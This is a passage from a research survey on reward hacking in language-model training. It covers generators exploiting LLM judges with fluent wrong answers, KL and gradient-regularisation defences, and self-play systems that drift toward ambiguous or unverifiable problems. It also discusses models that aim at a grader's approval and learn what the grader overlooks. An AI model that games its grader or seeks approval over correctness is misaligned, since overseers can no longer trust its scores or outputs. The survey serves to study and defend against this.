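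| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60 → 88 | 30 | 0.67 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59 → 94 | 21 | 0.85 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60 → 91 | 11 | 0.83 |
| | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62 → 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68 → 100 | 9 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B (61% at start) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 66 → 78 | 61 | 0.41 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 69 → 90 | 59 | 0.65 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | not recorded | 47 | 0.98 |
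| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 65 → 93 | 44 | 0.80 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 78 → 99 | 43 | 0.97 |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat under the best judge and fell under the worst ones. In one case it fell to 2% while the judge accepted nearly everything. No pairing gained more than 3.7 points of accuracy on average at any stage of training, about the size of the sampling error with 200 problems.

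To check whether the training recipe was too weak to improve these generators, Wang repeated it with a reward based on the correct answers. The 1.5B generator then gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The 0.5B generator gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve under the judges may have had nothing to do with them. But the recipe alone doesn't explain its collapse under the weaker judges, because its accuracy hardly changed with the correct reward.

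The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose early on in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a developer who watched only those answers could have thought that training was going well. In the four pairings Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the generator had become more consistent. With the 1.5B generator and the 3B Qwen judge, accuracy on the held-out problems rose 23 points in 50 steps when answers were sampled randomly, but only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when the generator always chose its most likely next word.

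### The judge's quality or the capability gap

There are two explanations for how fast and how far a generator exploits its judge. One is the capability gap between them. If that matters most, a judge is safe while it is far enough ahead of the generator, but a judge that works today will fail as the generator improves. The other is the quality of the judge itself, whichever generator it faces. In that case, a developer should look for the judge with the fewest mistakes to exploit.

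Wang measured the gap as logit(judge's AUC) − logit(generator's accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], and chose two comparisons in advance to separate the accounts. In the first, the gap was 2.40 for the 0.5B generator with the 3B Qwen judge and 1.49 for the 1.5B generator with the 7B Qwen judge. The 3B judge's fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, and settled at twice the 7B judge's level. If the gap determined how long a judge lasts, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5. The other comparison also contradicted the gap account's prediction.

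These results favour the judge's own quality over the gap, and so do the correlations across the 12 pairings. A judge's final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with its AUC but only −0.30 with the gap. However, the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, and it should be wider because the pairings share judges and generators. Neither measure was clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation. The two measures are hard to separate because, with only two generators, the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale, shifted by one of two constants.

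The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their generators, which is the case that worries people most. Only the 0.6B judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator did (58.5% against 61%). Wang cites a study of debate training in which hacking got worse when the judge was the weaker model. Gao's results with two generator sizes are some evidence that the gap between judge and generator is unimportant, but both generators were smaller than the largest models even at the time.

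Within each family the larger judge was harder to fool, but size is a poor guide across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict the damage. A rule written in advance selected the *calibration slope* from eight candidates. It measures how steeply the chance that an answer is right rises with the judge's raw score. On the eight pairings used to select it, its rank correlation with the final fooled fraction was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formulas and trained the 0.5B generator against three new judges. The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three pairs correctly. The average error in the predicted fooled fraction was 0.19 for the slope and 0.10 for AUC. These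 results are a good reason not to trust the 0.95, but they don't establish AUC as the better predictor, because a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six.

### Fluent errors, surface tricks and tampering

The answers that fooled Wang's judges mostly contained ordinary mathematical mistakes. One problem asks how many pictures three children drew in total. The 1.5B generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge gave this answer a score of 0.82. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 fooling answers. The first error was in the set-up in 127 of them, for example using the wrong operation, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The fooling answers weren't especially long and contained no strange symbols.

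Other generators learn *surface tricks*, such as odd formatting, that raise the score but are unrelated to the problem. A person who reads a few samples will usually notice these, and a filter may be able to remove them. A fluent wrong answer looks like the other answers, so somebody has to do the mathematics to find it.

*Tampering* with the scoring setup gets a high score without fooling the grader's judgment. A generator that can act on a computer may be able to reach the stored answers or interfere with the program that records the scores. The remedy is to isolate the scoring system, since a more discerning judge would not help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) similarly distinguishes bias in the judge from faults in the software around it. After months of running automated prompt optimisation, Wahi concluded that the search moves towards such errors rather than averaging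 them out.

### Which mistakes grow

Training doesn't amplify every mistake. Some studies find that a generator trained with a faulty checker makes only the errors it was already making, while others find that training greatly increases its errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation based on a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, that learned single-digit multiplication. The task had only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

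Their checker accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong one, so the number of checker errors stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, it ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times higher, the percentage rose by 60 points when the wrong answer was shared and still fell when the wrong answers were different.

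This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding an error on one problem makes the model more likely to repeat it on others, and rejecting it there makes it less likely again. Training therefore mostly suppresses an error that the checker accepts on only a few problems, but nothing counteracts one that it accepts on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

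Two graders with the same false-accept rate can affect training very differently. Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. At the higher learning rate, removing the shared error left the model 38 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones (standard error 9 points). A judge that tends to accept any fluent, well-formatted solution has something like a shared error, which may be why Wang's judges did so badly. Nobody has yet measured this effect on a full-sized language model.

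### Holding back the optimiser

If optimisation is what turns a grader's small mistakes into large ones, a developer can leave the grader alone and restrain the optimisation. The standard method is a *KL penalty*, which charges the generator for moving away from a reference model, usually its own starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible generator under this objective has a simple form:

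π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can make an answer at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was in the reference model. With β = 0.25, the limit is about 55, so a mistake that the reference model makes once in a million answers can rise to at most about 55 in a million.

The penalty is much less effective against common mistakes. Suppose the grader only accepts or rejects, and the reference model produces 10% right answers, 5% wrong answers that the grader accepts and 85% that it rejects. With β = 0.25, the best generator produces 60% right answers and 30% accepted wrong ones. Wrong answers make up a third of what the grader accepts before and after training. If the grader instead scores these wrong answers higher than the right ones, their share grows with training, and it grows more as β gets smaller.

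How well a KL penalty protects against rare grader mistakes depends on how large those mistakes can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not vanishingly rare, a generator can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from. If the errors are light-tailed, the penalty works as intended. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

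The penalty also limits useful learning. In Li's experiment with scattered errors, training without the penalty removed most of the errors and reached 98% accuracy, but a strong penalty preserved the original share of errors and kept accuracy at 82%. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved, with or without the penalty, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

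*Early stopping* means ending training when true quality peaks, or going back to the version of the generator from that point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hacking as a fall in true quality while the grader's score keeps rising, so a developer can't use the score to find the peak. Finding it requires many answers marked by a more reliable source. With Wang's 200 problems, a peak three points above the starting accuracy couldn't be told apart from noise. Where there is no ground truth, the developer can only guess how long it is safe to train, as DeepSeek did when it limited its reward models to the last 400 steps.

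Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer the generator towards answers that the grader is likely to judge correctly, however far they are from the starting point. They argue that a grader's mistakes are often narrow spikes. An odd piece of formatting might earn a wrong answer full marks, for example, while a slightly different version gets none. If true quality changes smoothly, two nearly identical answers with very different scores can't both have the right score. The method therefore favours generators whose reward barely changes when their parameters change a little, by maximising

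average reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the *gradient regularisation*. Calculating how this penalty changes would be expensive, so they estimate it by taking a small step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and comparing the two. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

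The test used GSM8K and a 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge that had access to the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The generators were also Qwen2.5 models. Before training, the 0.5B generator's accuracy was 3.0% and the 1.5B generator's was 37.5%. The table shows their accuracy after training, along with results for a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format.

| Reward | Generator | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
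|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When the generator was trained without restraint, it filled its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags, and the judge's scores shot up even though the judge had the answer key. A key makes a judge much more accurate on ordinary answers, but evidently a small judge with a key can still be distracted by answers that training has selected to distract it. The gradient also grew when the hacking began, so a growing gradient might serve as a warning sign where there is no ground truth.

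Gradient regularisation did best in every row, although the 0.5B figures average three runs and no repeats are reported for the 1.5B ones. It still fell short of the fixed rule, by 8 points for the larger generator and 15 for the smaller. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could also steer a generator towards broad grader mistakes rather than narrow ones. They saw no case of this, but Wang's fluent errors may be one. If a judge accepts nearly every wrong solution in a familiar style, small changes to a solution won't change its score much, so there is no sharp peak in the score for gradient regularisation to avoid.

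### Models that aim at the grader's approval

In all these experiments, the training algorithm favoured high-scoring answers, and the generator didn't need to know that a grader existed. Some alignment researchers are more concerned about a capable model whose own goal is a high grade, as opposed to one whose goal is what the grade is supposed to measure. A student who wants only high marks will at first study in much the same way as one who wants to understand chemistry, but will start to study differently after learning what the examiner overlooks.

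The argument starts from a planner that considers every possible plan and carries out the one its grader rates highest. If any bad plan outscores all the good ones, this planner will choose it, just as best-of-n does when n is large. Such a plan almost certainly exists in an open-ended world, since no known grader, human or artificial, is right about every conceivable input. A smarter grader doesn't solve the problem if the planner is smart enough to work out how the grader evaluates plans. Checking work may be easier than doing it when the work is honest, but not necessarily when the work is designed to pass the check. On this view, developers should avoid building models that aim at the grade, rather than try to build a grader that can withstand such a planner.

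One reply is that no real system considers every plan. People going to the shops think of two or three sensible routes, and a model that picks the best of a few plausible plans is on the left of the best-of-n table, where selection helps. Proponents largely agree. They say a model that cares about the outcome has reason to avoid plans that might fool its own judgment, while one that cares about the grade has reason to look for them. But hard problems may take a lot of search, and even a well-meaning planner can persuade itself to do something foolish, as people who fall for ideologies and scams do.

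Others reply that planning is too useful to give up. If developers who avoid it lose out to those who don't, somebody will have to make it safe. Making better plans more likely is closer to choosing the best plan than it seems, because the KL formula shows that it is the same maximisation with a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. How safe it is depends on the size of the penalty and on what counts as ordinary.

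Grant-makers also face this problem. They receive many proposals written to impress them, and they respond by tightening their reviews rather than giving up on reviewing. The proponents reply that grant-makers can't choose applicants' goals, but a developer has some influence over a model's goals. How much influence is unclear, because no one can yet reliably train a model to aim for correct answers instead of approval when both earn the same reward.

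The experiments address only part of this dispute. They show that optimisation can find a grader's mistakes even when nobody is looking for them, so giving a model the right goal wouldn't make a weak grader safe to train against. But Li's scattered errors became rarer with training, whereas a planner searching for them would have found them. Gao and colleagues note that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

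## When a model writes its own training problems

In *asymmetric self-play*, the solver gets a reward for solving problems, and the task generator gets a reward for writing problems that the solver finds hard. As the solver improves, the task generator has to find harder problems, so in principle training can continue without people writing new ones. But a reward for difficulty can favour the problems that the grader is least able to judge.

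### From Alice and Bob to Absolute Zero

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, proposed the scheme for agents that act in simple simulated worlds. One agent, Alice, acts for a while and then stops. The other, Bob, must either undo what she did or, after the world has been reset, reach the same end state. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

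R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −γ · t_B

where γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time Alice left him. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice sets a task in 5 steps and Bob fails, she gets 75 − 5 = 70. If the task took her 30 steps, she gets only 50 − 30 = 20, and if Bob matches her pace she gets nothing. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do.

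When Bob's task is to repeat what Alice just did, the task must be possible. His success is also easy to check by comparing two states of the world. But a language model that writes a mathematics problem hasn't shown that the problem has an answer.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a code executor, which runs the programs that a language model writes, to keep the model's problems checkable. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the executor runs the program to get the output. The executor rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs on two runs. The same model then has to work out a missing part, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself, and the executor checks the answer. Trained without human-written problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model improved its average on six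 mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, and its coding average from 56.6% to 61.6%.

### Paying for difficulty

The simplest reward for difficulty is 1 − s, where s is the solver's accuracy. The task generator gets 0.1 for a problem the solver gets right nine times out of ten, and 1 for a problem the solver never gets right. Impossible problems therefore get the highest reward, as do ambiguous ones whose official answer depends on a reading the solver never chooses. For tasks without exact answers, *J-Zero* (2026) uses a similar reward of 1 minus the average score from a judge.

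Zhao and colleagues set the task generator's reward to zero when the solver always or never succeeds, which *CompassPlay* (2026) describes as a common choice. This rules out most impossible problems, but not those the solver can get right only by luck. Suppose a program scrambles its input in a long calculation and returns a whole number from 0 to 3. If the solver can't follow the calculation, it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts per problem, the task generator's average reward for this problem is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for one the solver can work out half the time. The solver learns nothing from its lucky guesses, even though the answer key is correct.

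Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw something similar in a long training run on formal theorems in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. For each unsolved theorem, the task generator wrote a related problem that was meant to be easier. When the generator's reward depended only on the solver's accuracy, it increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements, and eventually over 80% of its problems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues prevented this by having a copy of the original model score each problem for relevance and clarity.

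A task generator can also meet a difficulty target without varying the kind of problem it sets. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of long multiplication. If the solver finds it hard, the task generator can keep setting multiplication problems and adjust the length of the numbers until the difficulty is right. The solver eventually stops improving, while the task generator still gets its full reward.

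### R-Zero rewards disagreement

An executor can't answer a mathematics problem written in ordinary words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, therefore used pseudo-labels from the solver's own majority vote. The solver answers each new question ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label. The task generator's reward, before any penalties, is

1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the answers match the pseudo-label and 0 when they all do. If all ten answers differ from one another, the fraction that match, p, is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

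Huang and colleagues chose one half because it maximizes the variance of the solver's right-or-wrong reward, which is p(1 − p) if the solver succeeds with probability p. They cite theoretical work suggesting that the solver has most to learn there. But the exact target may not matter much. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tried the one-half target in Absolute Zero, with p as the true success rate, and the final validation accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward.

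In R-Zero, p measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. "How many days is it from Monday to Friday?" could be answered "four" or "five". If the solver gives each answer half the time, the question earns the full reward even though it has no single right answer. A clear question also earns the full reward if five of the ten answers share the same mistake. The formula no longer favours every impossible question, but it still favours those on which about half the solver's answers agree.

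The task generator and solver start as copies of the same model, and each round has three stages. First, the task generator trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. A penalty reduces its reward for questions that share much of their wording with others in the batch. The generator then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each ten times. A question enters the training set only if between 3 and 7 of the ten answers match the most common one, which serves as the pseudo-label. Finally, the solver trains on these questions for 15 steps using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

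The 3-to-7 filter removes questions that are too easy, meaning those on which eight or more answers agree. Huang and colleagues argue that it also removes many unclear questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is badly posed. Without the filter, the average score fell by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning. But the easy questions it discards probably have the most reliable pseudo-labels.

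After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, improved its average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 (the main results table gives 49.9). With an untrained task generator it reached only 45.0, so training the generator accounted for more than half of the gain. Three other models gained between 2 and 5 points.

### The labels get worse

Huang and colleagues estimated how many pseudo-labels were right by sampling 200 questions from each round and treating GPT-4o's answers as the truth. The pseudo-labels were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first-round questions right but only 47% of the third-round ones. They conclude that the questions became harder, which made the vote less reliable. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports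 that the estimated accuracy of pseudo-labels also fell in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the check with answers from Gemini and extended it to a fourth round and two smaller models. The table gives each model's average mathematics score and the percentage of its pseudo-labels that were right.

| Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
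|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Score | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| | Labels right (%) | – | 70.6 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| 1.7B | Score | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| | Labels right (%) | – | 69.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 45.2 |
| 4B | Score | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| | Labels right (%) | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

The smallest model peaked after one round and the largest after three, although some of the differences are tiny. Wrong labels can't be the only cause of the decline, because label accuracy was about the same for all three models in every round. The 4B model improved in the third round, when more than half of its labels were wrong. This may be because many of the mistakes were unrelated to each other, since training suppressed scattered errors in the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also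 declined because the problems they wrote became less varied.

They also used a single model for both roles. Its pseudo-labels were right 63% of the time in the first round and 33% in the third, compared with 71% and 49% for separate models. Its score peaked after one round. They suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself, which fits the idea that a grader tends to miss mistakes it shares with the generator.

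In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for longer. In their tests, the 4B model started at 46.2, peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth. They had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 new questions from each of the first five rounds for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguities. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.6% were valid.

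The filter was supposed to help, but it made the problem worse. This is probably because the solver often gives the same answer each time to a clear question, which the filter discards as too easy, while an ambiguous question gets varied answers and passes. This also casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that the questions were simply getting harder. The first-round solver may have disagreed with GPT-4o more often because more of the questions had no definite answer.

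To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the other while trying to keep their difficulty the same. The model's final score was 46.5 when trained with the invalid questions and 49.9 when trained with the repaired ones.

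R-Zero's questions also became repetitive, despite the repetition penalty. In a sample from the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions. The penalty only compares wording, and it had split the most common type into 22 clusters, so each cluster looked rare. By the tenth round, the majority answer was right on just 2% of the valid questions.

When Li, Huang and colleagues trained the solver to reject invalid questions and gave the task generator no reward for repeating questions, the score reached 51.9 in the tenth round. Their method is a form of admission gate, as is VHG, which uses a stronger model to verify the problems.

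### Why more votes can entrench a mistake

Taking more votes improves the pseudo-labels if the right answer is the solver's most common one, but otherwise makes them worse. For example, if the solver answers a question correctly 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, taking more votes makes that mistake more likely to become the label.

| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
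| Chance that the majority is right | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

If the solver were right 60% of the time, 101 votes would give the right answer 98% of the time. Adding votes makes the solver's most likely answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right.

Training then makes the mistake more common. In a typical batch of ten answers to this question, six contain the mistake and match the pseudo-label. GRPO gives each of these six an advantage of +0.82 and each of the four right answers −1.22. If this raises the share of answers with the mistake from 60% to 70%, the chance that 11 votes produce the right label falls from 25% to 8%. R-Zero's safeguards don't prevent this, because a question with six matching answers passes the filter and gives the task generator a reward of 0.8.

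*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in models trained on their own majority votes. It also finds that the majority is wrong much more often on harder questions, so rewarding the task generator for hard questions leads it towards the ones where voting is least reliable.

DiagEvo, the method in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), filters out ambiguous questions by comparing the vote counts of the two most common answers. This can catch a close vote, but not a wrong answer that wins by a large margin. The paper also cites an earlier method that kept updating its majority-vote labels during training. That method improved at first but collapsed in longer runs.

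### How far self-marking falls short of true labels

In self-play, bad questions and bad marking occur together, so it is hard to tell how much damage each does. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of bad marking by using a fixed set of Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes people who always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. Every puzzle has one solution, which a program can check.

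A model graded each of its own answers several times, and the researchers discarded answers whose grades disagreed too much. They trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. For comparison, they trained the same model using the true solutions. All training used puzzles with two to five people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, scored 31.0% before training. One round of training raised this to 40.7% with its own verdicts and 46.6% with the true labels. Training on easy puzzles and then on harder ones gave 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% with the true labels. Comparing methods with the same training schedule, the gap between self-marking and true labels is roughly 4 to 9 points. Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points because they compare every self-marking method with the best result from true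 labels.

The gap depended heavily on model size. The 1B model started at 7.8% and reached at most 8.4% with its own verdicts, compared with 12.5% with the true labels. The 12B model started at 47.5%. When it also revised its answers in response to its own feedback, it reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with the true labels.

That result may not carry over to a broader set of problems, especially if some have no checkable answer. When the 4B model trained on its own verdicts about such a set of reasoning questions, it gained only 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test. Qi and colleagues also found that self-marking made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but hardly changed its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. The model mostly became more consistent at finding answers it could already reach, much as Wang's generators did when trained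 against a judge.

### Choosing a grader for each subject

A developer can reserve majority votes for problems that have no better grader. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) chose the grader according to how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. In arithmetic and algebra, checking takes about as much reasoning as solving, so they used a majority vote. They didn't ask the task generator for an answer key, because it was the same model as the solver and just as likely to be wrong. In programming, running tests is much easier than writing a correct solution, so they had the task generator write five tests with each problem. The solver's reward was the fraction of the tests it passed.

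Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters started from a one-paragraph prompt for each subject and improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. The improved scores are the best test scores from any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic. A comparison run that rewarded only the correct answer format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Learning the format could therefore explain about 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, but little of the gain on multiplication.

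Tests are a better grader than a vote only if they are correct, and nothing in this system checks them. In programming, the task generator is rewarded when the solver passes some of the tests but not all. If one of a problem's five tests has the wrong expected output, a correct program passes the other four and the generator gets its full reward. If all five tests were correct, the same program would pass them all and the generator would get nothing. The reward therefore favours faulty tests whenever the solver is good.

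### Partial credit for wrong answers

A grader's scoring method can mislead the task generator even when the answers come from a reliable source. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) examined this in self-play on physics. A model that handles both images and text designed scenes with moving objects, and a simulator calculated what would happen. The solver predicted quantities such as an object's position or velocity. Since exact answers would be rare early in training, the grader gave partial credit for close ones.

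The table shows the results over 100 rounds of training. The last column is the value of R-Zero's formula, 1 − 2|p − ½|, with the average score as p. It is a rough guide to how promising the tasks would look.

| Type of task | Average score | Exactly right | Formula applied to average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.373 | 0% | 0.75 |
| Inverse | 0.664 | 6.6% | 0.67 |
| Parameter | 0.787 | 5.4% | 0.43 |

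The solver never got a forward task exactly right, but its average score would make these tasks look close to the ideal difficulty. If only exact answers had counted, the formula would have given the tasks 0. The solver had learned to get partial credit with safe guesses. It answered that an object had started at rest in 746 cases and picked the middle value from a range of possible parameters in 145.

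Hu and colleagues replaced these tasks with multiple-choice questions. The simulator determined the right option, and the solver got full credit or none. On a separate physics test's questions about thrown objects, the model scored 54.9% after this training, compared with 45.9% after training with partial credit and 46.1% before any training. Exact marking may explain only part of the improvement, because the new version also included questions about what would happen if an object were removed, and the model was trained only once on each version.

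## Accepting only work that can be checked

Many of R-Zero's later questions had no right answer, so no grader could mark them correctly. Developers can keep such questions out of training with an *admission gate*, a filter on generated tasks. They can also accept only answers in a form that the available grader can check, such as a formal proof.

### A gate for generated programs

Most researchers have responded to collapse in self-play by redesigning the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gate, which filters the tasks a model generates, matters more. As in Absolute Zero, a single model (here Qwen3-4B-Base) writes short Python programs and then tries to predict their outputs. The gate admits only programs that finish and give the same output on two runs. A program that prints an unordered set of words, for example, can print them in a different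 order each time, so there is no single correct prediction.

A leak rate ε makes the gate adjustable:

F(task) = 1 if the program passes the check

F(task) = 1 with probability ε, otherwise 0, if it fails

At ε = 0 the gate is strict, and at ε = 1 it admits everything that has the right format.

The researchers also varied the two rewards. The solver's reward depended on either the program's true output or agreement among the solver's answers. In the agreement version, an answer that matched k of the 16 answers in its group (including itself) received a reward of k/16. The task generator's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the output the task generator had claimed.

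They repeated the experiment in a purpose-built language with 15 operations on integers, where every accepted program has exactly one output. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% on Python and 53% on the purpose-built one. The table shows the accuracy after training for all seven configurations.

| Gate | Task generator's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
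|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| Strict | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| Strict | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| None | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| None | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| None | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| None | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, every configuration with the gate improved and every one without it collapsed, regardless of which rewards were used. With the gate, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. The small-language results are less precise because a test of 150 problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

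The ungated runs failed in two ways. When the solver's reward came from agreement, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. As with R-Zero's majority votes, training reinforced the most common answer whether or not it was right. Once all 16 answers agreed, nothing pushed the model away from a shared mistake. On Python, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong. Ambiguous programs make this failure easier because working through the code carefully can lead to different answers, so the solver gets more agreement by repeating a stock answer.

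When the solver's reward came from the true output, ungated training failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals were displayed. The recorded output was only one of several possible ones, so the reward carried little information. This couldn't happen in the small language, where ungated runs with this reward stayed near their starting accuracy.

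Agreement works surprisingly well on questions that pass the gate, given that the gate only checks that a question has a definite answer and doesn't give the solver that answer. Presumably the model's most common answer to these short programs was usually right. A gate like this wouldn't help with clear questions that the model usually gets wrong in the same way.

### Why a better-informed task generator sped up the collapse

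Without the gate, and with a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python model collapsed sooner when the task generator knew the true outputs than when it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this unexpected result the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They argue that a task generator with access to the truth concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge fastest. The solver's reward still has no connection to the truth, so faster convergence means the solver settles on wrong answers sooner.

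The evidence for the paradox is weaker than that for the gate. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in how quickly they got there. In the small language, the better-informed task generator ended with higher accuracy (38% against 18%). The researchers also report a single accuracy for each configuration, with no measure of how much it varies between runs. Still, the result shows that accurate information in one part of the loop doesn't protect the rest. With the strict gate, the same pair of rewards led to 67% accuracy.

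### How much a gate can leak

To test how strict the gate must be, Pu and colleagues varied the leak rate ε while neither reward depended on the truth. At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems hardly changed (67.4% to 66.8%). Accuracy on the new problems was still 65.1% at ε = 0.20, but it was 0.4% at ε = 0.40.

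A developer who watched only a broader average that included other coding tasks would have missed the collapse of the skill the model was practising. That average was 32.9% at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and fell below that only at ε = 0.70.

The leak rate is the gate's false-accept rate, so the base-rate problem from grading answers also applies to tasks. If half of the generated programs are invalid, a gate that leaks 5% of the invalid ones produces a pool that is about 5% invalid. If the task generator gets worse and 90% of its programs are invalid, the same gate produces a pool that is 31% invalid.

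This feedback may explain why self-play tolerates fewer errors than ordinary training. Pu and colleagues cite a proof that, on a fixed set of tasks, training with a noisy grader does harm only when the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. When the model collapsed, their gate was admitting every valid program and only 40% of the invalid ones, far from that limit.

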